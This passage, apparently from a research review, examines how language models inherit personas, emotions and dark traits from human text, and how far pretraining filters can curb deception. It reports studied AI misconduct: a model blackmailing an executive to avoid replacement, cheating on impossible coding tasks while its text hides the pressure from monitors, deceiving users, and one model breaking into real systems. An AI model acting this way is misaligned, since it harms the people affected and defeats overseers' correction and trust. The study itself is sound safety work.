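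Nadaf tested whether the relevant structure exists before the bad training begins. He or she had the Qwen model process the same responses twice, first with the speaker described as dangerously reckless and then as carefully cautious. Since the responses were identical, any difference in the model's internal activity came from the description of the speaker. Nadaf collected these differences into a small set of directions. Blocking them throughout fine-tuning on bad advice cut the misalignment rate from 27.7 per cent to zero, while blocking random directions changed nothing. Adding them to the original model raised misalignment to as much as 45.4 per cent.

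However, the blocking also stopped the model from learning the narrow bad behaviour, so it may have interfered with learning more generally. Nadaf also took the directions from a model that had already been through post-training, so although they existed before the bad fine-tuning, they may not have come from human text.

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, reject the idea that a model fine-tuned on bad data has switched to an evil persona. They used the model's internal activity before fine-tuning to measure how similar each test question was to the bad training data. The closer the question, the more evil the fine-tuned model's answer tended to be, with an average rank correlation between distance and evil of −0.73 across twelve combinations of model and dataset. They found no such pattern when they instructed a model to play an evil persona.

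Rewriting the training data in a different format, such as turning bad medical advice into computer code with the same content, cut the misalignment rate by an average of 52.5 per cent. In one model, the internal direction associated with bad medical advice closely resembled the one for bad financial advice but had almost nothing in common with the one for insecure code. Removing the insecure-code direction from a model trained on bad medical advice made that model worse. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) likewise found that internal activity before the narrow fine-tuning, even in the pretrained model, could be used to predict how well aligned the answers to particular questions would be afterwards.

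These results count strongly against a single evil character that takes over everywhere. They count less against an account in which many characters compete and the context helps decide which appears, as in the seafood experiment. But that account predicts less, because its defenders can always suppose that a different format brings out a different character. Li and colleagues can predict which questions will get bad answers, and anyone defending the persona account should be able to do at least as well.

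### The Assistant among its neighbours

If post-training selects the Assistant from characters in the corpus, something like the Assistant should exist before post-training. Marks and colleagues cite a study by Lu and colleagues that found it. Lu and colleagues recorded a model's internal activity for many personas and identified an "Assistant Axis", a direction that appears to represent being an AI assistant and the traits that go with it. *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona* (2026) describes this axis as the top principal component of the personas, the direction along which they vary most.

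The Assistant sits at one extreme, close to helpful professionals. Steering a model away from that extreme seems to make it "forget" that it is an AI assistant. Some conversations, such as emotional ones, can also move it in that direction without steering, making it behave less like an assistant.

The same axis exists in the base models, where it appears to represent human characters who resemble the Assistant. The helpful professional character therefore probably existed before post-training. It is somewhat reassuring that the characters nearest to the Assistant are decent, but the drift during conversations shows that post-training doesn't firmly keep the model in the Assistant character.

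Researchers may overlook some of the features a model acquires after it learns from human text. Marks and colleagues acknowledge that these may be harder for people to interpret than features learned from the text itself. Some features appear only in post-trained models (under 1 per cent of features in one study), and they often concern refusals or questions about the model's own emotions.

### Desperation, calm and blackmail

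Anthropic's *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar et al., 2026) traces a human trait from stories to misconduct. The study began with 171 words for emotions, such as "happy", "desperate" and "brooding". For each word, Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote paragraph-long stories about a character feeling that emotion, twelve on each of 100 topics, for a total of more than 200,000 stories.

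They then fed the stories back through the model and found a direction for each emotion, called its emotion vector, using the averaging and subtraction described earlier for flattery. For each emotion, they averaged the model's activity from the 50th token of each story onward, by which point the emotion should be apparent, and subtracted the average across all the emotions. They also removed patterns that explained much of the variation in activity on emotionally neutral text, since these were unlikely to be related to emotion.

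A vector found this way might respond only to words like "afraid", so the team tested it on messages without such words. In one test, a user reported taking Tylenol for back pain, and the team varied only the dose. As the dose became dangerous, activity along the "afraid" vector rose and activity along the "calm" vector fell. Steering with the "blissful" vector while the model processed an activity also made the model more likely to choose that activity, and steering with the "hostile" vector made it less likely to.

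Anthropic's summary, *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), reports that the model inherited the emotion vectors from pretraining, and that post-training changed when they activate. In Sonnet 4.5, post-training increased the activation of "broody", "gloomy" and "reflective" and reduced that of more intense emotions such as "enthusiastic" and "exasperated". The vectors mostly follow whichever emotion is relevant to the text at that moment, rather than a lasting mood. This includes a character's emotions when the model is writing a story.

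The blackmail test resembles the simulation that Skladany described. In the test, the model plays Alex, an email assistant at a fictional company, and the executive having the affair is in charge of replacing it. An early, unreleased version of Sonnet 4.5 used blackmail in 22 per cent of runs across a set of such scenarios. The released version rarely does so.

The "desperate" vector represented another person's desperation and then the Assistant's. It first became active when the model processed emails in which the executive begged a colleague to keep quiet, and again as the model wrote Alex's reasoning. It peaked when Alex noted that only seven minutes were left and chose blackmail.

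Steering showed that the vector helped cause the behaviour. Adding "desperate" raised the blackmail rate, and adding "calm" lowered it. Subtracting "calm" produced extreme replies, such as "IT'S BLACKMAIL OR DEATH." A moderate amount of "anger" increased blackmail, but a large amount led the model to reveal the affair to the whole company, which destroyed its leverage. Weakening "nervous" also increased blackmail, as if the model were less hesitant. People behave similarly when they are furious or stop worrying about the consequences.

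This helps answer a question the blackmail example left open, whether the model threatens as a cornered character would or because it has worked out that a threat is useful. The two are hard to separate because Alex reasons about what blackmail would achieve, but a representation of human desperation makes Alex more likely to act on that reasoning. A system that only calculated its advantage would have no obvious reason to give it up when angry.

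Anthropic found a similar pattern in programming tasks with requirements that no honest solution could meet. The "desperate" vector rose with each failed attempt and peaked when the model considered cheating. Steering with "desperate" increased cheating, and steering with "calm" reduced it. When the researchers weakened "calm", the text was full of outbursts in capital letters. When they strengthened "desperate", cheating rose just as much, but the reasoning was sometimes methodical and showed no emotion, so someone who monitored only the text could have missed what was pushing the model to cheat.

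Anthropic calls these patterns "functional emotions" and does not claim that the model feels anything. *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* (2026) disputes part of the comparison with human emotion. It argues that Claude's representations alter its output without reorganising attention, the speed of decisions or motivation, as emotions do in living things. This objection concerns what to call the vectors and does not affect the blackmail results. A more practical limitation is that the researchers steered the model artificially, so the results show what strong desperation can do, but not how much ordinary misconduct it causes.

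### Questionnaires for dark personalities

Lulla, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *"Dark Triad" Model Organisms of Misalignment*, started from three antisocial human traits known as the Dark Triad: Machiavellianism (cold manipulation), narcissism and psychopathy. They first studied 318 people with questionnaires, moral dilemmas and games, including one in which the participant could lie to another player for money. People who scored high on the dark traits tended to have less sympathy for others' suffering, but not necessarily less understanding of what others felt.

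The team then fine-tuned seven language models from OpenAI, Google and Meta on standard personality questionnaires. Each training example paired a statement from the questionnaire with the answer that would score highest for the trait, either "strongly agree" or "strongly disagree". The Machiavellian set had only 36 statements. The team then tested the models on a different personality questionnaire and on the empathy scale, dilemmas and lying game from the human study. The results below are averages over the seven models.

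| Measure | Before fine-tuning | Machiavellian | Narcissistic | Psychopathic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machiavellianism, 1 to 5 | 2.73 | 4.22 | 3.81 | 3.96 |
| Understanding others' feelings, 1 to 5 | 3.62 | 3.63 | 4.16 | 3.84 |
| Not enjoying others' pain, 1 to 5 | 4.64 | 2.39 | 3.17 | 2.89 |
| Approves harm that is wrong by rules and by results | 22% | 54% | 40% | 50% |
| Selfish lies, out of 3 chances | 1.03 | 1.43 | 1.62 | 1.53 |

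The Machiavellian models became much more willing to approve harm, but their measured understanding of other people's feelings hardly changed. One would expect this if training had changed a tendency but not the knowledge behind it. Training on the opposite answers lowered the personality scores to below their starting level.

This is one of the few experiments here that test human deceit itself, and the effect on lying was fairly modest. Even before fine-tuning, the models told a selfish lie in about one of every three chances. The training was also more direct than training on insecure code. Having a model agree with a page of manipulative statements comes close to telling it what sort of character it is, so it is not very surprising that the character carries over to a lying game.

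The match with human personalities is looser than the paper suggests. All three kinds of dark model scored highest on Machiavellianism, whichever trait the team had tried to instil. Lulla and colleagues point out that lying went with narcissism in both people and models, but their statistical model of the human data was no better than guessing the average at predicting narcissism in people it was not fitted to. The fine-tuned models had become so specialised in short questionnaire answers that they were of limited use for anything else. They gave answers about lying and harm, but nobody tested whether they would deceive a real user during a task.

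### Is there anything behind the Assistant?

The main doubt about the persona selection model is whether the language model has goals beyond those of the Assistant persona. One view is that it does, and that it plays the Assistant only while doing so serves those goals. A drawing popular among AI researchers depicts this view as a shoggoth, a tentacled alien from horror fiction, holding up a friendly mask. The opposite view is that the language model runs the Assistant as an operating system runs a program, and has no goals of its own. If so, anyone who fully understood the Assistant could predict the behavior of the whole system.

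Marks and colleagues also describe an intermediate possibility, in which a simple mechanism selects which persona to show. Suppose a model can simulate Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge stops at 2020. Its developers train it to deny knowing anything about the 2024 Olympics. It could learn to simulate an Alice who lies, or it could learn to switch to Bob, who really doesn't know, whenever the Olympics come up. In the second case, the system as a whole would deceive its users although no character in it was lying. Removing human liars from the training data would not prevent this, and a search for internal features of lying might find none.

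One experiment shows that the Assistant's preferences can affect what the model writes in the user's voice. Marks and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a message from a user who was about to flip a coin. Heads would mean a harmless problem about dice, and tails would mean working out how to poison a city's water supply. The model had to continue the user's message rather than answer it. It wrote "heads" 88 per cent of the time and "tails" 1 per cent. Across many variations of this test, the base model usually gave the two outcomes about equal probability.

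So post-training had changed more than the Assistant's replies. Someone who holds the shoggoth view could conclude that the model itself has acquired preferences. Someone who holds the operating system view could answer that the Assistant's traits have spread to the other characters. The test result is consistent with both views, but it rules out the idea that a post-trained model simply predicts text without favouring any outcome. In the interview with Qureshi, Evans guesses that most sophisticated agency in current models works through personas. He sees reward hacking as a possible exception, a drive to earn reward that is not fully part of the Assistant's character.

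Reinforcement learning could make such exceptions more common. Networks have learned to play chess and Go at a superhuman level from random starting parameters, without human games to copy, so goal-directed behaviour does not require a human character. Marks and colleagues expect language models to keep reusing personas as long as that is the easiest way to do what training rewards. They had not noticed this account getting worse at predicting behaviour in 2025, when post-training grew a great deal, but they describe this as an intuition and not a measurement. Højmark and colleagues measured growing attention to the grader during reinforcement learning, which is a reason not to rely too much on that intuition.

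*PerMix-RLVR* (2026) offers indirect evidence. It reports that after reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, models' performance varied less with the persona they were told to adopt, but they played the persona less faithfully. One test was to write maths solutions in the manner of a kindergartener. This may mean that reinforcement learning weakens characters in general, or only that it fixes the Assistant more firmly in place, and the two would have very different implications for safety.

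The account needs findings that could count against it, because it can easily explain many failures. When asked whether 3 + 5 = 8, Claude Haiku 4.5 said no, then yes, then apologised. Marks and colleagues suggest that the model was trying and failing to portray a consistent character. That may be true, but this kind of explanation could be used to explain away almost any behaviour that looks unlike a person's.

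A model that pursued the same unfamiliar goal in every kind of text, including text with no Assistant in it, would be harder to reconcile with the account by Marks and colleagues. They also expect a deceptive Assistant to produce internal activity similar to that produced by human deception in the corpus. If models regularly deceived people without that activity, the strong form of the account would be wrong. The example of Alice and Bob shows one way this could happen.

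The most direct test of the persona account would be to pretrain two otherwise identical models, one on text that includes villains and one on text with as few as possible, and then fine-tune both on the same insecure code. If the account is right, the model trained on fewer villains should become less broadly hostile. Vetter and colleagues considered adding or removing such documents during pretraining but lacked the computing resources.

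## Knowing about deception and being inclined to deceive

Pretraining one model on text that includes villains and another on text that doesn't would show how much a model's inclinations depend on the corpus. Researchers have run a similar experiment on knowledge, by removing text about hazardous biology, medicine or weapons before pretraining. Whether their results carry over to deceit depends on how closely knowing about deceit is tied to practising it, and people can know a lot about deceit without being inclined to deceive.

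### Four people and a lie

| Person | Knowledge of deceit | Ability at their best | Propensity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud investigator | How frauds work and why people fall for them | Could run a convincing fraud | Very seldom deceives |
| Novelist | What liars want and how they talk | Could write a lie that would fool a real person | Invents things openly, and is about as honest in life as anyone else |
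| Poker player | When a bluff pays and what gives it away | Can fool skilled opponents | Bluffs all evening at the table, perhaps never elsewhere |
| Very sheltered person | Almost none | Perhaps a crude lie | Honest so far, with little temptation |

The released Claude Sonnet 4.5 resembles the fraud investigator, since it evidently knows what blackmail is but rarely blackmails anyone in Anthropic's test. An investigator is safe only as long as they stay honest, and someone might bribe them. Similarly, a user might trick a model into helping or, if its parameters are public, retrain it.

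A novelist can write a convincing swindle without deceiving anyone, because readers know it is fiction. A language model with an email account can much more easily go from writing a lie to telling one, because it can send the lie to someone who may believe it.

A poker player who bluffs at the table but files honest tax returns has to know what is part of the game and what isn't. Claude Mythos 5 failed to make this distinction when it broke into real systems while writing that it was in a simulation. A single rate of deceit, averaged across poker and tax returns, would misdescribe the player in both settings, and the same is true of a model that bluffs in games but is honest with users.

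A person sheltered from deceit has no record of lying, but this is weak evidence about how inclined they are to lie. Under pressure, they might still lie to avoid blame. They could also help a con artist by repeating a false story they sincerely believe. Similarly, a model that knew nothing about deceit could do harm without being inclined to deceive, for example by writing to a scammer's victims because it saw nothing odd in the request.

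### A model that never learned the biology

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025; published at ICLR 2026) trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch and varied the training data. They wanted to keep out biology that could help someone make a weapon. As a stand-in, they used less dangerous facts from the same fields, covered by a multiple-choice test called WMDP-Bio.

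The simplest filter dropped any document containing at least two terms from a long list, which removed 8.4 per cent of the pretraining documents. A less strict version used a small classifier during midtraining to keep documents that the first filter would have dropped but that were probably harmless. Each version took less than 1 per cent of the computing power needed for training.

Always picking the longest answer on WMDP-Bio would score 46 per cent, compared with 25 per cent for random guessing, so the team dropped the questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also ran a version in which the model rated each answer separately, so that it could not compare them. The filtered models scored about as well as chance on this version. Their scores on other subjects and on common-sense reasoning hardly changed, although EleutherAI's *Deep Ignorance*, a plain-language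 account by the research group that led the work, mentions a slight drop in general knowledge with the strongest filter.

The filtered models were also hard to retrain. O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned them for 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens of the missing biology, and the models' scores rose but stayed below the unfiltered model's. For comparison, they tested circuit breaking, a post-training method that scrambles a model's internal activity on a forbidden subject. It worked well at first, but a little fine-tuning, even on ordinary Wikipedia text, undid it. Resistance to retraining matters most for open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and alter.

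The filtered models could still use information supplied in the prompt. When the prompt included a summary of the relevant biology paper, they answered questions about it almost as well as the unfiltered model. Adding circuit breaking prevented this, but no defence held when an attacker combined fine-tuning with information in the prompt.

O'Brien and colleagues also tried replacing the removed facts with false ones. They had Claude rewrite the biology papers with errors and mixed the altered versions into midtraining. This often raised the filtered models' scores, possibly because text that merely sounded like biology helped them guess. A developer who tried to protect a model by training it on misleading accounts of how fraud works might have the same problem.

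The models were small and had not been post-trained to follow instructions, and the tests measured recall of facts, not the ability to make anything. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that 300 million tokens is not much fine-tuning. They expected attackers to have more trouble finding good data than computing power, and cite the WMDP tests and datasets, which cost over $200,000 to produce.

Kyle O'Brien, the lead author, has since become more worried. On the forum LessWrong, O'Brien (2026) says that the paper may have been too optimistic and that filtering alone is not enough for open-weight models. The paper had argued that a model with a search tool would add little to what a person could find alone, which seemed reasonable in the summer of 2025. By autumn 2026, O'Brien was getting "tremendous uplift" from Claude agents that automated experiments, despite already knowing how to code. A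 reader of the original work had also warned that a model that reasons well enough might reconstruct the missing facts from general chemistry and physics.

### Filtering single words

Removing whole documents discards a lot of harmless text. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) filtered individual tokens instead. They tried to keep medicine out of their models while leaving in the rest of biology. A news report about Syria, for example, could lose only its sentence on a skin disease. In one version, the model could still read the medical tokens but was not trained to predict them. In the other, a placeholder replaced them.

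The placeholder worked best. With it, the largest model (1.8 billion parameters) predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about one seven-thousandth of the computing power. When the researchers removed whole documents instead, the fraction was about one-thirtieth. The effect grew with model size over the range they tested, but they warn that much larger models might learn from the few examples that slip through. Answers to medical questions were often nonsense, such as the claim that bone cysts are "a type of bacteria". Performance in the neighbouring field of biology fell slightly.

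The filtered model could still recognise medicine as a subject. When Rathi and Radford trained it to refuse health questions and answer ordinary ones, it refused health questions twice as often as the unfiltered model, without refusing more of the ordinary ones. They suggest it only had to notice that the words were unfamiliar. But it was much worse at telling neurology from infectious disease.

That finding is a problem for anyone who hopes to apply the method to deceit. Medicine has its own vocabulary, but lies are usually told in everyday words, so they would stand out as unfamiliar less often. A model asked whether a message is a scam also needs to tell one kind of half-truth from another, and the filtered models lost the ability to make that sort of fine distinction.

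### A third of a small margin

Developers have used filtering on their own models with smaller effects. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, describe an experiment at Anthropic that removed harmful text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Accuracy on hazardous questions fell from 33.7 to 30.8 per cent, where guessing gives 25 per cent. Anthropic reports this as a 33 per cent reduction, because the model lost a third of its advantage over guessing:

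(33.7 − 30.8) / (33.7 − 25) = 0.33.

The absolute drop was 2.9 percentage points, and the unfiltered model's score was low to begin with. Scores on general knowledge, code and prose did not drop significantly.

The Chinese company Moonshot has tried filtering on a far larger model, Kimi K3.1 Pro. *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (Baptista, 2026) reports that the company removed data about hacking from both the corpus and the reinforcement-learning tasks, but kept general coding skills. The model scored 81.0 per cent on a test of finding and exploiting software flaws, against 90.5 per cent for a similar version without the restrictions, and still did better than its predecessor. This is a small reduction for such a deliberate effort. Finding a bug to fix it takes much of the same skill as finding one to exploit, and Moonshot wanted to keep that skill.

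Deceit draws on the same understanding of other people as tact and kindness do, so in this respect it looks more like hacking than virology.

### Why an inclination might survive

O'Brien and colleagues noticed that their success in filtering out biology text seemed to conflict with the results of filtering out toxic and otherwise harmful text, which had sometimes left models easier to attack. They suggested that a filter can remove most sources of scientific knowledge because that knowledge is precise and comes from a small part of the corpus, whereas a propensity, such as a readiness to go along with harmful requests, needs no precise knowledge, so removing text does not reliably prevent it. A model might even need to understand bad conduct to resist it.

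They present this explanation as speculation, and they arrived at it after seeing the results. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues review the later evidence in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) and find much the same split. Filtering out an entire scientific domain can give lasting protection, but filtering to prevent simple propensities does not. However, they also report that filtering worked poorly for some niche scientific topics, so a topic can evidently be precise and still be hard to filter out. They add that one filtering attempt was ineffective in gpt-oss, OpenAI's open-weight model.

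Others expect filtering to do more. Rathi and Radford guess that their results extend to character and dangerous propensities. Chen and colleagues suggest that removing descriptions of effective deception by AI systems could make models less able and less inclined to deceive. Neither team has tested this on descriptions of human deceit. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) found that once good examples were added to the corpus, filtering text about AI did little more to reduce Dark Triad traits, but that filter did not target text about human schemers.

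How well filtering works may depend more on whether something is concentrated in a few documents or spread across many than on whether it is knowledge or a propensity, and the two distinctions match only loosely. The fact that Paris is the capital of France would be very hard to filter out because it appears in almost any large corpus. Pangolin's habit of answering in German came entirely from a small set of documents, so a filter could have prevented it easily. If spread matters more, filtering might work on an unusual kind of deceit, such as a trick that only a few manuals describe, but not on lying in general.

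Changing what a model knows after pretraining also takes far more training than changing how it is inclined to behave. Three hundred million tokens did not fully restore the missing biology knowledge, whereas 36 questionnaire statements were enough to make the models of Lulla and colleagues more Machiavellian and somewhat more inclined to lie. This comparison overstates the difference, because those models had already read about human scheming throughout pretraining. A model that had never read about scheming might need much more training before it began to scheme.

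### A lie needs no manual

Suppose a customer asks a shop's AI customer service agent about a late parcel. The parcel is still in the warehouse, but the agent writes, "Your parcel has been shipped." To tell this lie, the agent needs to know where the parcel is, expect the customer to believe the message, and have some reason to prefer keeping the customer content over telling them the truth. It can learn the sentence itself from thousands of truthful emails. A filter for deceptive text would remove none of those emails, because the sentence is true in each of them.

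An agent would usually find whatever else it needs to deceive someone in the task itself. In the blackmail test, Alex learned everything it needed from the company's emails. O'Brien and colleagues showed that models trained on filtered data readily use information given in the prompt. This presumably applies to office secrets as well as virology, and filtering the training data can't remove emails that are written later.

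More elaborate deceit takes more knowledge and skill. Someone trying to get a fraud past a bank's checks has to know what the bank checks. Forging a convincing lease takes some knowledge of the law, and keeping up a false identity for months takes planning and a good memory. An AI system trying to escape its monitors would benefit from knowing how they work. Much of this knowledge is precise and fairly concentrated, so by O'Brien's own reasoning, filtering might weaken it.

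A little arithmetic shows how this could matter even if the inclination stayed the same:

rate of successful deceit = share of opportunities in which the model tries × share of attempts that succeed.

Suppose a model tries to deceive in 2 per cent of cases (the success rates that follow are invented). If it tells a plain lie to a trusting customer and this works nine times out of ten, it succeeds in 1.8 per cent of all cases, and filtering does not change that rate. If it attempts an invoice fraud that works three times out of ten, it succeeds in 0.6 per cent of all cases. Removing what the model knows about payment checks might cut the fraud's success rate to three in a hundred attempts, and the overall rate to 0.06 per cent. The model would still try to deceive as often as before, but it would be much less dangerous to a company's accounts department.

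Clumsiness at deception might also make an agent less inclined to deceive. In the earlier example of a rule-breaking agent, training favoured breaking the rule because the monitor caught only one in ten breaches. If the agent were so clumsy that the monitor caught three in ten, the expected penalty would rise to 1.5, more than the extra reward of 1, and training would favour keeping the rule. Knowledge and propensity would then not be independent. The effect may not last, however, because an agent that practises for long enough in reinforcement learning can work out what the monitor misses.

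### What a model might lose

O'Brien and colleagues and Chen and colleagues found little or no general decline in ability after filtering, and Rathi and Radford found a slight decline in biology. But their tests covered school subjects, common sense, code and prose, and none involved anyone trying to deceive someone. The fields they removed also don't come up in most conversations, whereas understanding why people hide things is useful in almost any conversation about other people.

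Filters meant to remove harmful text can also remove useful text. In *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (2026), an audit of pretraining filters, annotators marked 76 sentences as practical information worth keeping, and one annotator worried about what people with a medical condition would lose. These annotations show what people value in the text but don't measure a trained model's performance.

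Chatbots play villains less convincingly than good characters, though filtering of their training data did not cause this. In *Too Good to be Bad*, Yi, Jiang and colleagues (2025) asked leading chatbots to play 800 characters, mostly from novels, and had another language model deduct points whenever they fell out of character. Scores averaged 3.21 for moral paragons, 3.14 for flawed but decent people, 2.71 for egoists and 2.62 for villains. "Deceitful" was among the traits the chatbots portrayed worst when playing villains. In a scene that called for two cunning rulers to test each other with hints and false charm, Claude Opus 4.1 had them shouting insults and shoving.

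These chatbots had almost certainly read plenty of well-written villains. Yi and colleagues blame safety training after pretraining, which they think penalises deceptive language more than plain aggression. The cause remains uncertain because they compared finished chatbots, not one model before and after such training. If they are right, training a model not to deceive can also make it worse at portraying deceit, even when its training data includes villains. Filtering villains out of the data would also leave it with less to draw on. A novelist who wanted a co-author would notice the difference, and so might a teacher who uses role-play to show pupils how manipulation works.

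The other likely drawbacks are still conjecture, because none of these filtering experiments removed human deceit. For example, a scam text might begin "Hi Mum, I've dropped my phone, this is my new number" and go on to ask for money. Each sentence is ordinary, so a model can warn the recipient only if it knows that strangers pretend to be people's children. It could learn this just as well from a newspaper article about the scam as from the scammers' messages, so a filter that kept the articles might do little damage. But filters have particular trouble telling reports about harmful text from the text itself, as Mendu and colleagues found with news reports of hateful statements.

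Negotiation would probably suffer too. When a landlord says that three other people want the flat, an assistant acting for the tenant has to judge whether this is true. If it believed every such claim, it would cost its client money, even if it was always honest itself.

Victims of abuse might lose the most. Someone may write that their partner reads all their messages because he worries about them, and has asked them to stop seeing a sister who "causes trouble". They may describe this as love and ask only how to be less annoying. To recognise the pattern, a model has to know how controlling people behave and explain themselves. It could learn much of this from first-person accounts of abuse, and Vetter and colleagues found such accounts among the pages that most strongly activated their models' harmful features.

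A developer could restore some of the missing knowledge by putting a guide to scams or coercive control in the model's prompt, and the biology results suggest that the model would use it well. O'Brien and colleagues propose something similar for hazardous science, with databases that only trusted users can open. But it is hard to tell when the guide is needed. The person who asks how to be less annoying has not mentioned abuse, and a model that detects nothing wrong has no reason to fetch the guide.

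## What a filter removes and what it misses

A developer who wanted to filter out human deceit and aggression would have to decide which texts count as deceitful or aggressive, and some are hard to classify. Friends planning a surprise party by email might agree to tell Sam that everyone is busy that evening. They mean to deceive Sam, but they are honest with each other. A war memoirist may describe killing people and be ashamed of it, proud of it or both. The transcript of a perjury trial includes a witness's lies word for word, along with the cross-examination that exposed them. A novel may be full of characters who lie and still not mislead its readers.

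### Lies look like other sentences

*What if Deception Cannot be Detected?* (Velutharambath, Sassenberg and Klinger, 2025) defines a text as deceptive if it misrepresents what its author believes, whether or not it is true. Someone who thinks the Sun goes round the Earth but writes the opposite to seem educated is being deceptive, even though the sentence is correct. By this definition, the novel and the friends' emails to each other are not deceptive. The message telling Sam that everyone is busy is deceptive, and so are the witness's answers within an otherwise honest transcript. Aggression needs a similar distinction, perhaps between text that threatens or abuses someone and text that describes violence.

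A filter has access to the text but not to the author's beliefs. To test whether lying can be detected from text alone, Velutharambath and colleagues asked people to argue for a statement in writing and then report what they really believed. In two of their three collections they also asked beforehand, in case writing the argument had changed anyone's mind. Lying had almost no relation to the many verbal signs of it that psychologists have suggested, such as simpler sentences, fewer uses of "I" and less detail about time and place. Automatic detectors that did well on some older collections scored close to chance on these texts, and language models classified most of the texts as honest, regardless of model size.

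These arguments were written for an experiment, with little at stake. A phishing email contains more clues, such as an urgent request for a password, so a filter for known kinds of fraud should do better than a filter for lies in general.

### Topic, wording and endorsement

Filters can select text by its topic, its wording, or whether it endorses the conduct it contains. Blocking web addresses is a crude way to filter by topic. *Toxicity of the Commons* (2024) notes that the makers of FineWeb and Meta's Llama 3 did this, and that it may remove much of the pornography but leaves other offensive text. Developers filter by wording with lists of forbidden words or classifiers trained on rude comments. Word lists catch text that discusses a slur as well as text that uses it. Mendu and colleagues filtered by endorsement, using their distinction between promoting a harm and discussing it.

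The table gives a rough guess at how each kind of filter would treat five invented texts.

| Text | Filter for topics of deceit and violence | Filter for rude or violent words | Filter for endorsement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emails planning Sam's party | May remove | Keeps | May remove, since the friends recommend lying |
| War memoir | Removes | Probably removes | Depends on the author's attitude |
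| Transcript of a perjury trial | Removes | Keeps | Keeps |
| Novel with a liar in it | Depends on the plot | Probably keeps | Probably keeps |
| "Hi Mum, this is my new number" | Keeps | Keeps | Keeps |

The last text is the only real attempt to cheat anyone, and all three filters would probably keep it because it does not mention deceit, contains no rude words and recommends nothing. Few people write in favour of lying, and people who are lying have good reason to hide it. A filter that judges endorsement should therefore work better for aggression than for deceit, since people who threaten or hate others often say so openly.

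Harmful pages are hard to filter accurately, especially those that promote hate and violence. Mendu and colleagues trained a small classifier, HarmFormer, to imitate the judgments of a larger language model. For pages promoting hate and violence, its precision was 0.59 (59 per cent of the pages it flagged were flagged correctly) and its recall was 0.44 (it found 44 per cent of the pages it should have found). For sexual content, the figures were 0.92 and 0.88. The larger model, checked against human experts, also did worse on hate and violence than on sexual content. HarmFormer's precision would be lower on a real corpus, because its test pages contained a much higher proportion of harmful text than the web does.

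### Filtering 500 billion tokens

Most of the text a filter removes can be acceptable, even if the filter correctly keeps 97 per cent of acceptable text. Suppose a corpus has 500 billion tokens, of which 2 per cent, or 10 billion, are unwanted. A classifier that catches 90 per cent of the unwanted text removes 9 billion of those tokens and leaves 1 billion. If it also wrongly flags 3 per cent of the other 490 billion tokens, it removes 14.7 billion acceptable tokens.

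If u is the unwanted share of the corpus, c the share of unwanted text that the classifier catches and w the share of innocent text that it wrongly flags, then

unwanted share of the removed text = c × u / (c × u + w × (1 − u)).

The second column below uses the same classifier on a rarer trait.

| | 2% of corpus unwanted | 0.1% of corpus unwanted |
|---|---|---|
| Unwanted tokens removed | 9 billion | 0.45 billion |
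| Innocent tokens removed | 14.7 billion | 15 billion |
| Unwanted tokens left | 1 billion | 0.05 billion |
| Unwanted share of the removed text | 38% | 3% |

For the rarer trait, the developer throws away about 33 harmless tokens for each unwanted one. To reduce that ratio to one to one, the developer would need a classifier that wrongly flags only about one harmless token in 1,100. Developers can set a classifier to flag less text, but it will then catch less of the unwanted text.

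The filter also misses a lot of text. A billion tokens is about as long as 10,000 novels, and 0.05 billion is about as long as 500. The unwanted share of the first corpus falls from 2 per cent to about 0.2 per cent, so the trait would appear much less often in training, but the model could still learn what it looks like. If the filter used a lie detector that worked no better than chance, the share would not fall at all, because the filter would remove lies and honest statements at the same rate.

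### Whose text disappears

Filters wrongly remove more text from some parts of the corpus than from others. In *What Are They Filtering Out?*, Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025) read 55 technical reports on language models and tested seven filters on samples of Common Crawl. They looked up the people named in each sample and counted how many mentions of them each filter removed. A widely used list of sexual words removed 4.2 per cent of mentions of Western women and 2.3 per cent of mentions of Western men. For people from postcolonial countries and minorities, it removed 3.0 per cent of mentions of women and 1.6 per cent of mentions of men. The classifiers removed less than 1 per cent for every group, though again slightly more for women.

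These margins are small, and the researchers counted mentions of people rather than text written by them. Still, one of the five most common matches for a list of hateful terms was the phrase "married to". Two filters for general quality removed far more text and affected men most, but one of them kept about nine in ten of the sentences that the harm filters had flagged, so text that passes a quality filter may still be harmful. The harm filters also disagreed with each other, and one classifier flagged only 36 per cent of the sentences that another had flagged as harmful.

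Blocking pornography has also removed writing in African American English and text connected with LGBTQ+ people, according to *Toxicity of the Commons*.

A June 2026 audit, *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, compared four such filters with human judgment. Two annotators would have kept 88.5 per cent of the filtered text they looked at, including a sentence flagged by automatic systems that describes a Black woman singing "aggressively" in the early 1970s. The researchers deliberately chose many sentences on which the systems disagreed, and the annotators agreed with each other only moderately, so the figure for a whole corpus could be quite different.

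The audit also found that the list of sexual words flagged 76.8 per cent of sentences mentioning transgender people and 48.5 per cent of those mentioning cisgender people. These rates are so high because the comparison covered only sentences that at least one of the four filters had flagged. The list of hateful terms flagged sentences mentioning cisgender people slightly more often. All four filters missed 2,948 sentences that a separate safety model classed as toxic or demeaning.

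A filter for deceptive wording might treat some groups unfairly. Velutharambath and colleagues cite research in which honest people speaking a second language gave simpler and less detailed accounts, both supposed signs of lying. Liars in individualistic cultures tend to say "I" less often, while those in collectivist cultures tend to say it more. A filter trained to detect lies in American English could therefore remove honest text by immigrants.

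### Two plans to filter for conduct

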